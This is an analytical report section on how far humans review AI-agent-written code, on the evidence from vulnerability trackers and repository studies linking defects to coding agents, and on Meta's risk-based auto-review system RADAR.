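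### How much code staff at AI laboratories still read

Staff at AI laboratories have gone further than most in giving up line-by-line reading, but people often confuse what they say about writing code with what they say about reading it. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had not written code by hand for eight months, but this does not mean he had stopped reading it.

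Osmani (2026) gives the clearest first-hand statement about reading. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, published in September 2026, Osmani withdrew earlier advice to review every generated line and wrote that at Anthropic "not every line gets a careful human read anymore". A person still approved what merged and decided how closely to look. The typical engineer there was merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Osmani added that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. If reading time and speed had stayed the same, people would now read at most an eighth of the code. This is an inference from Osmani's figures, which do not include the share people actually read.

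Osmani also reports an Anthropic analysis which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Osmani observes that careful people had missed most of these bugs, and suspects that code that fails in use often looks fine in the diff. But the analysis covers only bugs that reached production, so it is weak evidence about the value of careful reading.

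In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write that the team now aims for "the minimum amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces on a weblog, they call asking whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. In November, Osmani (2026) reported in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Two team members had told Willison in July that people still reviewed critical changes manually.

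In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports the team's published results, in which merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Better models could also account for some of the improvement. Paddo's main objection is that Claude does all the AI reviewing, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the code and the review.

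The target also misses anything that reverts and incidents do not record, including the shared understanding Houck wants to protect. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of large projects long before AI. It is more useful to ask whether at least one person understands each important part.

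OpenAI has described a more extreme project, though mainly how its code was written. According to ericfode's summary in *Harness Engineering*, three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any by hand. Reading a million lines once at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, or nearly all the working time of the three original engineers over those months, so they are unlikely to have read it all at that speed.

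When nobody has read a system closely, it can remain unclear who is responsible for it until it fails. At OpenAI, employees outside the infrastructure team can now use AI to build applications that depend on the company's shared data systems. Tang, who leads that team, told Every, a technology publication, that the team becomes responsible when such code breaks: "Nobody owns it anymore except us."

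## Bugs and vulnerabilities found after merging

When merged code breaks, the team repairing it can ask who wrote the change, whether an agent helped and who approved it. But a researcher studying thousands of defects across many projects has only the version history and whatever the developers wrote down. These records can show that agents' mistakes reach users, but they rarely show whether a reviewer looked at the faulty code before it was merged.

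### Tracing a defect back to its review

Suppose customers of the online shop discover that they can use the same voucher twice. To learn whether an agent wrote the bug and a person approved it, a researcher would go through four steps:

1. Find the commit (a saved set of edits) that fixed the bug.
2. Take the lines that the fix removed or altered, and look up which earlier commit last changed them. Git, the usual version-control program, has a "blame" command for this. Researchers call the method SZZ, after the initials of its inventors.
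3. Check the earlier commit for signs of an AI author, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author.
4. Find the pull request that brought this commit into the main code, and look up who reviewed it.

Most defects are excluded at the first step. A bug that nobody has noticed has no fix, and developers often repair known bugs during other work without mentioning it. Even published security flaws often lack a fix that an outsider can find. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, had scanned 46,831 advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) by late March 2026, and only 24% came with a fix.

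The second step can identify the wrong change. If an agent renamed a variable in the voucher code last month, the history lists the agent as the last to edit that line, even if a person wrote the faulty logic years ago. If the bug is an omission, such as a missing check on whether a customer has already used the voucher, there may be no old line to look up.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) used a cruder version of this step, which traces the bug to the last commit that changed the same file before the fix. The paper compared this method with line-by-line tracing on 357 human bug fixes, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether the earlier change came from AI or a person. However, line-by-line tracing attributed only about 4 of the 357 to AI and the cruder method about 7, so they would have agreed on nearly all of them even if they had attributed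 different changes to AI. The comparison also doesn't show how often both methods identified the wrong change.

At the third step, the result depends heavily on which signs of an agent the researcher looks for. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code in public repositories up to late 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex had opened 814,522 of the pull requests in the AIDev collection, but Khosravani and Mockus could trace only 843 commits to it, because projects usually squash its commits when they merge, which erases its name. Researchers who trace bugs through commits will therefore miss nearly all of Codex's mistakes while finding many of Claude Code's.

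The fourth step may produce no result, since a developer with the right permissions can add a commit directly to the main code without a pull request. Even when a review exists, an approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the faulty lines.

These losses multiply. Suppose that researchers can find a fix for 24% of agent-introduced vulnerabilities, that the history points to the right change in 80% of those cases, and that half of the agents' commits still carry a signature. Researchers would then identify 0.24 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 10%, of the vulnerabilities before looking up any reviews. Only the 24% comes from real data, and it describes advisories in general. The other two figures are assumptions, but even if both were 100%, researchers would identify only 24% of the vulnerabilities.

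### Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025. According to the project's methodology page, the software collects advisories from public databases, finds the fixes, traces the repaired lines to earlier commits with git blame, and checks those commits for signatures of 40 AI coding tools. A language model then identifies the vulnerability from each fix and assesses whether the AI-marked commit introduced it. This check should rule out commits in which an agent only renamed a variable, although the researchers warn that the model can misjudge borderline cases.

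Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the radar linked AI-written code to 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 from 2025, which brings the total to 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives the same total for 20 March, so the March figure apparently covers only the first 20 days. The radar's latest figures, which run to 24 March, total 78 vulnerabilities, including 43 rated critical or high in severity.

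Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, thinks the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. His estimate draws on projects such as OpenClaw, an AI agent with more than 300 advisories. Its developers appear to have relied heavily on AI, but they removed most of the AI signatures, so the radar can confirm only about 20 cases.

If AI had caused all 300, the radar would have missed 14 of every 15 in that project. But a project built mostly with AI can also contain human mistakes, and other projects may have kept more of their signatures. The estimate is an informed guess, not a calculation from a representative sample.

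Missing signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Of the 35 cases in March, the radar attributed 27 to Claude Code, 4 to GitHub Copilot, 2 to Devin and 1 each to Aether and Cursor. It attributed none to Codex, which rarely shows up in commit records. Zhao says Claude Code tops the list mostly because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

### Why the count gives no rate

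Zhao told The Register that the 78 cases are a lower bound and shouldn't be read as a share of the 46,831 advisories (0.17%), because the other advisories include AI-written code that the radar could not recognize. Zhao also noted that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits. If those commits were as risky as any others, one might expect them to account for about 2,000 of 50,000 vulnerabilities.

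But that expectation is too high. Many of the advisories concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Much of the agents' code is probably in small personal projects, where nobody searches for vulnerabilities or publishes advisories. Agents' code would probably account for well under 4% of current advisories even if it were as risky as people's code and every signature survived.

To compare the risk, researchers would need the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of agent-written code and of human code of similar age and use. The radar provides only a partial count of vulnerabilities in agent-written code, and no line counts. Suppose agents added 10 million lines to widely used projects in one month and 60 million lines two months later, and researchers traced 6 vulnerabilities to the first batch and 36 to the second. The count would have risen sixfold, but the rate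 would still be 0.6 per million lines.

The count also depends on how hard people look, and in 2026 they began looking much harder, with help from AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs for the year by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to AI-assisted searching. The research group Epoch AI (2026) also thinks discovery has become easier, but adds that more people may have become interested in looking. AI is not the whole explanation, since Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that monthly CVE counts had already begun growing faster in October 2022.

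Extending Georgia Tech's monthly counts to the autumn would therefore probably show a rise, even if agents were introducing no more vulnerabilities than before. The share of vulnerabilities linked to AI authors could fall at the same time, because AI also finds old mistakes in human code.

The general surge in disclosures is too small and too late to explain the radar's jump from 6 to 35. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. That total took half a year to double, while the radar's count rose almost sixfold by March. Attention to a few AI-built projects may explain more of the jump. OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent cases on the radar's front page, so many people were evidently searching it for flaws.

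Counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend less on how many researchers are searching than counts of published ones do. The Next Web reported that in the first half of 2026, known exploited vulnerabilities grew by 10% over the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. This suggests harm grew much more slowly than disclosure. But most of these figures cover code whose authorship is unknown, so they don't show whether agents' code is more or less safe than people's.

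### Three cases from introduction to fix

One of the OpenClaw vulnerabilities is CVE-2026-31998, which the radar attributes to Claude Code. It was in a plugin that lets people send instructions to the OpenClaw agent through Synology Chat, a workplace chat program. The owner could restrict access to users on an allowlist. But if the owner turned this restriction on and left the list empty, anyone with access to the chat program could give the agent instructions and have it use its tools.

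The flaw affected releases 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, so the developers presumably removed it in the next one. A reviewer could easily have missed it, because it appeared only when the list was empty. The faulty plugin could pass the obvious test, which is to put one person on the list and check that the plugin accepts that person and refuses a stranger. To find the flaw from the diff, a reviewer would have had to ask how the plugin should treat an empty list.

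The radar doesn't show whether a reviewer had that opportunity. Its public list includes each vulnerability's severity, the AI tool, the programming language, the model that verified the case and a description, but not who approved the change, and its method doesn't include checking the review. The 78 cases are good evidence that AI-written vulnerabilities reach published software. But some may come from changes that a second person approved and others from changes that nobody read, so the cases are poor evidence that human reviewers miss such vulnerabilities.

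*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-generated code in public repositories, gives two more examples. GitHub Copilot introduced a command injection risk into the open-source project hysteria2, which might have let an attacker add commands to an instruction the program sends to the operating system. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed the risk. In librealsense, a library for depth-sensing cameras, Copilot wrote code that used undefined variables, and the program failed when it reached them.

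These two descriptions don't name a reviewer either, but one of the defects would have needed a reviewer more than the other. Routine automated checks can usually find an undefined variable before a person opens the change. Command injection is harder to find because someone has to work out whether an outsider can control the text that goes into the command. If a person did approve both changes, the missed undefined variable would raise more questions about the project's automated checks than about the reviewer's reading.

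### Flaws in merged security changes

Pull requests about security should get unusually careful review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 of them, all written by AI agents, from the popular repositories in AIDev. The researchers ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, on each project before and after the change. They found that 104 of the pull requests (15.4%) added at least one new warning.

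Projects merged many of these. Adding up the results for the five agents gives the following totals:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Closed and merged pull requests had warnings at almost the same rate. If maintainers had been rejecting changes because of these weaknesses, the closed ones should have had warnings more often. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in one direction to 7 in the other, so some filtering is possible, but strong filtering is unlikely.

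The most common warning in merged pull requests was for path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. At least 57 of the 87 path traversal warnings were in merged code. Inefficient regular expressions were the most common weakness overall, with 306 of the 853 warnings (36%), but 289 of those were in 15 Copilot pull requests that projects had rejected. These expressions are text-matching rules that can take so long on certain inputs that an attacker can stall the program.

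Rabbi and colleagues write that some vulnerabilities pass through review, but their data show only that merged code contained them. Many agent-authored pull requests in these repositories had no recorded human review, and the study doesn't separate those from the rest. A Semgrep warning may also be a false alarm. For example, a maintainer would be right to merge a flagged line after seeing that no outsider could control the file name.

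*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same data, found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than their other work, and that projects merged fewer of them. The results suggest that maintainers were responding to complexity and wordiness, which were more closely associated with rejection than explicit security topics were. Rabbi and colleagues found that inactivity and missing tests were also common reasons for rejection. Maintainers apparently treated security changes with caution, but this did little to separate flagged code from unflagged code.

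The two studies also used different definitions of "security-related". From the same 33,596 pull requests, Siddiq and colleagues counted 1,293 as security-related, almost twice as many as Rabbi and colleagues. The 15.4% and the merge rates therefore might not hold for the other group's selection.

### Five agents compared with human authors

Rabbi and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so their results don't show whether agents introduce weaknesses more often than people do. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared all the agents' pull requests from the same repositories with 4,027 human ones and followed the merged changes for 90 days.

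Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns of eight classes of vulnerability, such as passwords written into the code or database queries assembled from pieces of text. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. With all agents pooled, no class was significantly more common in their code than in human code, and two were less common: passwords and similar secrets (0.9% against 2.2%) and code that executes text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%).

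The combined result for agents mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 59% of the agent pull requests in this analysis and had a rate of 2.5%. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Its pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more places for a pattern to occur. Per line, Claude Code's rate was only slightly higher than the human rate.

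Kraishan also compared pull requests of similar size. Agents and people differed only in the largest group, where the agents' code had slightly fewer patterns per line. This is mildly reassuring about large changes, but the results don't cover the biggest ones, which are the hardest for a person to review. Kraishan left out pull requests with more than 5,000 added lines, assuming they were automatically generated.

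The eight classes also leave out most of what went wrong in OpenClaw. The search looks for dangerous lines of code, so it can't detect missing checks, such as a plugin that doesn't block strangers or a page that doesn't require a password when it should. Zhao describes an agent building something without authentication as "a design flaw baked in from the start". The finding that none of the eight classes is over-represented doesn't show whether agents make more or fewer mistakes of that kind.

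For later maintenance, Kraishan counted reverts. Khosravani and Mockus did too, but for commits rather than pull requests, and for a partly different set of agents:

| Study and agent | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan: Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Claude Code | 10.5%* | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Cursor | 11.4%* | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Copilot | 12.5%* | 11.5% |
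| Kraishan: Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus: Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus: OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Chance could easily explain the differences from human authors in the rows marked with an asterisk. In the other rows, developers revert agents' work more often than people's in some cases and less often in others, so neither study supports a general claim that they revert it more often. This fits the flat revert rate at the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied.

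Kraishan's rates are suspiciously high, though. They imply that developers undid one in nine human pull requests within three months, while the human rates in the other study are between 0.9% and 1.6%. Part of the gap arises because Kraishan counted pull requests, which can contain many commits, but the method probably explains more. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. As described, this would also count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, so a frequently edited file would have a high "revert rate" whoever had worked on it.

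The difference in revert rates between Codex and humans may partly reflect the repositories they worked in. The human pull requests all came from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. The revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other repositories. If those repositories were quieter projects with one developer and few commits, Codex would look better for reasons unrelated to its code.

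In Kraishan's data, files changed by Claude Code and files changed by people had about the same amount of later work. Kraishan reports a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code, compared with 5.3 for people, but this measure divides the commits to a single file by the size of the whole pull request, and Claude Code's pull requests were longer. The medians work out to about 2.5 commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and about 2.8 for a typical human one.

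### Who fixes an agent's bugs

Khosravani and Mockus also tried to measure directly whether agents cause bugs. Each time a person fixed a bug in a file, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to that file. They then compared how often this happened with the agent's share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code wrote 30% of a project's commits, for example, one would expect about 30% of the fixes to follow one of its commits. Fixes followed Claude Code's commits only about a third as often as expected, and the ratios for OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56. Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence against the idea that AI systematically introduces more defects.

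The measure covers only fixes by people, which is a serious weakness. In hysteria2, Copilot introduced the vulnerability and also helped to remove it, so a count of human fixes could miss that case. Such cases may be common. In the same study, 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 41.8% of human commit messages in the same projects. A developer who builds a feature with Claude Code will probably ask Claude Code to repair it too. If so, many of its mistakes would not be counted, and the ratio would be low however many it made.

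After 20 projects began using Claude Code, the share of commits that were bug fixes rose in 18 of them, typically by about 10 percentage points. As at the customer-support software company, the extra fixes could be for new bugs or old ones. To tell which, researchers would have to trace both AI-written and human-written fixes back to the faulty code and check how old it was.

### Why warnings, reverts and incidents disagree

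Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can make AI-written code look worse than these studies of merged work do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human-written functions from open-source projects with versions that language models wrote from descriptions of those functions. Across 787,562 pairs, the AI versions had more security warnings than the human ones in Python and Java, and more severe ones. In C, where people often mismanage memory, the human code had more high-severity warnings.

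Kraishan found fewer warnings in agents' code, and both results could be right. Improta and colleagues examined code that a model wrote from a short description, before anyone had tested or reviewed it. Kraishan examined pull requests, which an agent may have tested and a developer may have corrected before they were opened. The studies also used different models, languages and rules. A difference in rules alone can change the result. An early version of Kraishan's rule for path traversal matched ordinary references between files, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

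The pairing is a strength of the study by Improta and colleagues because the person and the model had the same task. In public repositories, developers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they write the login system themselves and give the agent the documentation, the agent's work will produce fewer warnings even if it writes worse code.

Warnings also measure something different from reverts and incidents. Suppose an agent adds three defects to the online shop. The first is an outdated hashing method used to name temporary files, which is harmless there but triggers a scanner warning. The second crashes the checkout page for everyone, and the team reverts the change within the hour. The third is a missing access check that lets any customer read anyone else's order history. It may not appear among the warnings or the reverts until someone exploits it a year later.

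Most bugs resemble the second and third more than the first. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs were reported most often. A security scanner has no rule for how the shop's discounts should combine. But many of the defects that Improta and colleagues counted in AI code were patterns such as unused parameters, which are untidy but unlikely to cause an outage.

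A project's own checks can make the measures differ more. If the shop scans every pull request and refuses to merge any with a warning, its merged code will have almost no warnings, but the number of wrong discounts could stay the same. A low warning count may therefore reflect the project's automated checks rather than its agents or reviewers.

Outages are rarer than warnings or reverts, but companies investigate them more thoroughly, and those investigations could connect a failure to the review of the change that caused it. The accounts that companies release seldom do this. The engineer in Chen and Stratton's study whose employer tied outages to AI-generated code described the new approval rule but not how the faulty changes had passed review before then. Osmani writes that careful people had missed most of the bugs in the claude.ai incidents, but doesn't establish how many of those bugs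 an agent had written.

When a company blames an "AI-assisted change", the phrase can cover several kinds of failure. An agent may have written faulty code that a reviewer approved. An engineer may have followed bad advice from a chatbot while changing a setting by hand, with no AI-written code involved. Or an agent with too much access may have changed a running system without opening a pull request. Closer reading of diffs could have prevented only the first kind. Even then, readers can't count it as a failure of human review unless the company also reports who approved the change and how long they had to read it.

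## Deciding which changes a person must read

A team that cannot read every change has to choose which ones a person will read, and reviewers already make rough choices of this kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports how willing reviewers said they would be to accept various kinds of change that had passed their automated checks. For human-written changes, 86.2% were willing to accept routine cleanup and 23.0% were willing to accept a performance change. For AI-written changes, the figures were 73.6% and 12.1%. Reviewers trusted AI less even with routine work, but the kind of change mattered far more than who wrote it.

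Riskier changes don't always get more attention from reviewers. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' pull requests did not reliably get the usual scrutiny when they changed both a program and the infrastructure that runs it. The study also looked at 2,232 pull requests from contributors who had no permission to change the repository themselves. Someone else reviewed 82.7% of the pull requests written by humans and 63.6% of those written by agents.

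Software could make the choice instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that AI agents approve ordinary changes, while people approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law holds a named person accountable. Automation seldom authorizes merges in public projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 such merges, or 0.07%. Meta, however, already merges hundreds of thousands of changes this way.

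### How RADAR approves a change

Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues present it as a response to the growth in the size and number of Meta's changes. A change goes through six stages, and in most cases a failure at any of them sends it to a human reviewer:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. The author may be a person, an AI system, or a fixed program that makes the same edit in many places, such as renaming a function. Meta vets each fixed program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review.
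2. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial reporting law, and anything that needs extra reviews. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation. Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from stored prompts called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them.
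3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious failure in a running product. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% of all changes. The limit is usually 20% for AI-written changes and 50% for those from trusted runbooks.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. To approve it, the reviewer must place every edit in a safe category, such as documentation, added tests or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security flaw disqualifies the change.
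5. Automated tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.
6. RADAR merges an AI-written change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge a qualifying change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

Each organization within Meta can adjust these limits. One organization has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

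When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It could review 25,000 in a day. The median time its changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. It probably means human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long to close.

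Meta later relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the effect is unknown. They write that the relaxation did not make the system less safe, but they report incidents and reverts only for all 535,000 changes together. These combined figures could mask a higher rate of incidents or reverts among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk.

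### Whether RADAR's changes needed a human reviewer

Changes that RADAR reviewed at Meta were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. This is good evidence that RADAR lets few serious failures through, but it does not show that human review would have added nothing, because RADAR selects changes for their low risk. For example, an edit to a comment is very unlikely to cause an outage whether or not anyone reads it.

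An earlier test of the risk score shows that selection alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) ranked about 181,000 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The half that their best model ranked as riskier contained 88.5% of the incidents, so the safer half had about one eighth the incident rate, even though Meta required peer review for both at the time. RADAR adds several more filters to the score, so one would expect a much larger gap.

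The published rates also divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the roughly 204,000 it did not merge. If none of those ever reached the main code, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. RADAR's revert rate would then be just over half that of other changes, and its incident rate about 1/31 of theirs. The correction is probably smaller, since people presumably merged some of the 204,000 after reviewing them.

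The most direct evidence about human review is in a footnote about experts who examined every incident among RADAR's changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. This is some evidence that review would not have prevented the incidents, especially as faults tend to look more obvious in hindsight. But it probably covers very few cases. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. One fiftieth of that rate would be about 20 incidents in 535,000 changes. The experts' judgment also doesn't cover smaller bugs that never became incidents.

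Meta could measure what human review adds by taking changes that RADAR is ready to merge and sending a random half of them to a human reviewer first. Both groups would contain the same mixture of changes, so a difference in later incidents would be due to the review. But incidents are so rare, at one per 25,000 changes, that the experiment would need more than two million changes to have a good chance of detecting an effect even if review prevented half of them.

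An easier test would be to have people read a few thousand RADAR-approved changes, without telling them about the approval, and count the real defects they find. Meta may already have some of this information. When a human author merges a change and a colleague reviews it later, the colleague's findings show what RADAR missed. Adams and colleagues do not report those findings.

### What a risk score leaves behind

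To explain the Diff Risk Score, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company has 100,000 changes, of which 100 would cause an incident:

| Group | Changes | Harmful changes | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

Flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, so reviewers should spend their time on them first. But 40% of the harm is in the unflagged changes. A person who reads all 10,000 flagged changes will also find it hard to stay alert, because 9,940 of them would not have caused an incident.

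Reading only the flagged changes is worthwhile if reviewers then detect a much larger share of the harmful ones. Suppose they had been skimming all 100,000 changes and catching 20 of the 100 harmful ones. If they spend the same hours on the 10,000 flagged changes and detect half of the 60 harmful ones there, they catch 30. If skimming had already caught 30, they would gain nothing. With this score, the detection rate has to rise by more than two thirds to make up for the 40 harmful changes that nobody reads.

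The 60% is also higher than the published test results. At the same 10% limit, the best model Abreu and colleagues tested caught 42.3% of incidents. That would leave 58 of the 100 harmful changes unflagged, and the detection rate would have to more than double.

A less obvious weakness is that the score learns from past incidents, and a fault causes an incident only if reviewers miss it. Suppose changes to the online shop's discount code contain 100 serious errors a year and reviewers catch 95. The records show only five incidents, so a model may learn that discount changes are fairly safe. If the shop then stops reviewing them, all 100 errors go through. The published tests of the score could not reveal this because they used changes made when people routinely reviewed Meta's code. RADAR's restriction to simple kinds of change should reduce the danger, but a company that relied on the score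 alone would be more exposed.

Meta first used risk scores to let teams merge low-risk changes during busy periods, such as the holiday shopping week, when some teams had previously stopped merging. According to Meta, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes during one major event in 2024 with "minimal production impact". People still reviewed changes in the usual way, so a mistake in the score removed only one of several protections.

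A company can also use the score to add human review where the risk is highest. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, tested this in a randomized trial with 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could still merge if they gave a reason.

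Reviewers in the second group wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of the changes. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%. Total processing time increased by less than half a percent. Active reading time rose by only 1%, so the extra reviewer seems to have added little close reading.

Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents, although their trial may have been large enough to detect a substantial effect on them. Among the riskiest 5% of changes in the 2023 data, slightly under 1% caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, enough to detect a reduction of roughly 40%. A lower risk score is weaker evidence than a fall in incidents, because code authors may learn to lower the score without making the code safer.

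The score can also help reviewers choose which part of a change to read. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of code to which the model gave most weight. In changes that had caused outages, these blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and they covered the lines that experts held responsible about 54% of the time. Highlighting the same amount of code at random would cover those lines about half as often. But a reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would often not see the faulty lines, and the study did not test whether highlighting makes people neglect the rest.

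### Predicting how much work a review will take

Teams may also want to know which changes will take the most review time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent-authored pull requests from the AIDev collection. They defined a pull request as high-effort if its total of reviews and comments was in the top fifth. Their model predicts this from information available when the pull request opens, such as its size, file types and description length.

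If maintainers select the 20% of pull requests predicted to take the most effort to review, they find 69% of the high-effort ones. Among the shop's 1,000 pull requests, 200 of which are high-effort, they would find 138 and miss 62. Maintainers could then ask for a plan or a smaller change before anyone starts reading.

Size accounts for most of the model's ability to predict how much effort a pull request will take to review. Given a random pair of pull requests, one that took a lot of review effort and one that took little, the model ranked the first higher about 96% of the time, while ranking by lines changed alone did so 93% of the time. In repositories the model had not seen, the figures were 83% and 65%, so its other inputs helped more there. Predictions based only on the wording of the description were hardly better than guessing.

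These predictions estimate reviewers' effort, so a team should not use them to decide which changes are safe. People merged 28.3% of the pull requests within about a minute, and such a pull request will usually count as low-effort because nobody had time to discuss it. The predictions therefore partly reflect which changes people tend to leave unread. A two-line error in the shop's rounding rule could take little effort to review and still be expensive if missed. Dao and colleagues also found that the model missed some high-effort pull requests that were small and seemed safe but stalled because the agent could not deal with a reviewer's feedback.

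### Splitting large changes

When a change is unusually large, Meta's risk display shows its author advice to submit "incremental smaller changes". Much similar advice is based on the Cisco study, which did not test whether splitting a change helps reviewers find more of its defects.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports an experiment on splitting changes for review. The researchers gave 28 developers and students about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game, with three planted defects. The changes covered two unrelated tasks, adding a new behaviour for one of the enemies and reorganizing existing code. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the others received a separate pull request for each task.

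| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting did not improve detection in this experiment, but there were so few participants that the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better. The reduction in false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance, so splitting probably makes code easier to interpret correctly. Even before splitting, the whole change was small enough to satisfy the usual guidelines, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an agent divided a 2,000-line change into ten parts.

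Splitting a large change also adds review time. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI review tool, notes that every review has a fixed overhead, mainly from switching between tasks, so small pull requests take more time per line. At 400 lines an hour, the shop's reviewer needs two and a half hours to read 1,000 lines. If each switch takes five minutes, dividing the change into ten pull requests adds nine switches, or another 45 minutes.

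Some parts may also have to wait for others to merge. Developers often submit a large piece of work as a stack, in which each change builds on the one before and has to merge after it. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen et al., 2026) studied 29,580 stacks in 15 open-source projects. A stacked change typically took 2.6 times as long to merge as a standalone change of similar size. Developers also had to move about a third of stacked changes to a different base during review, for example because someone had revised the change underneath.

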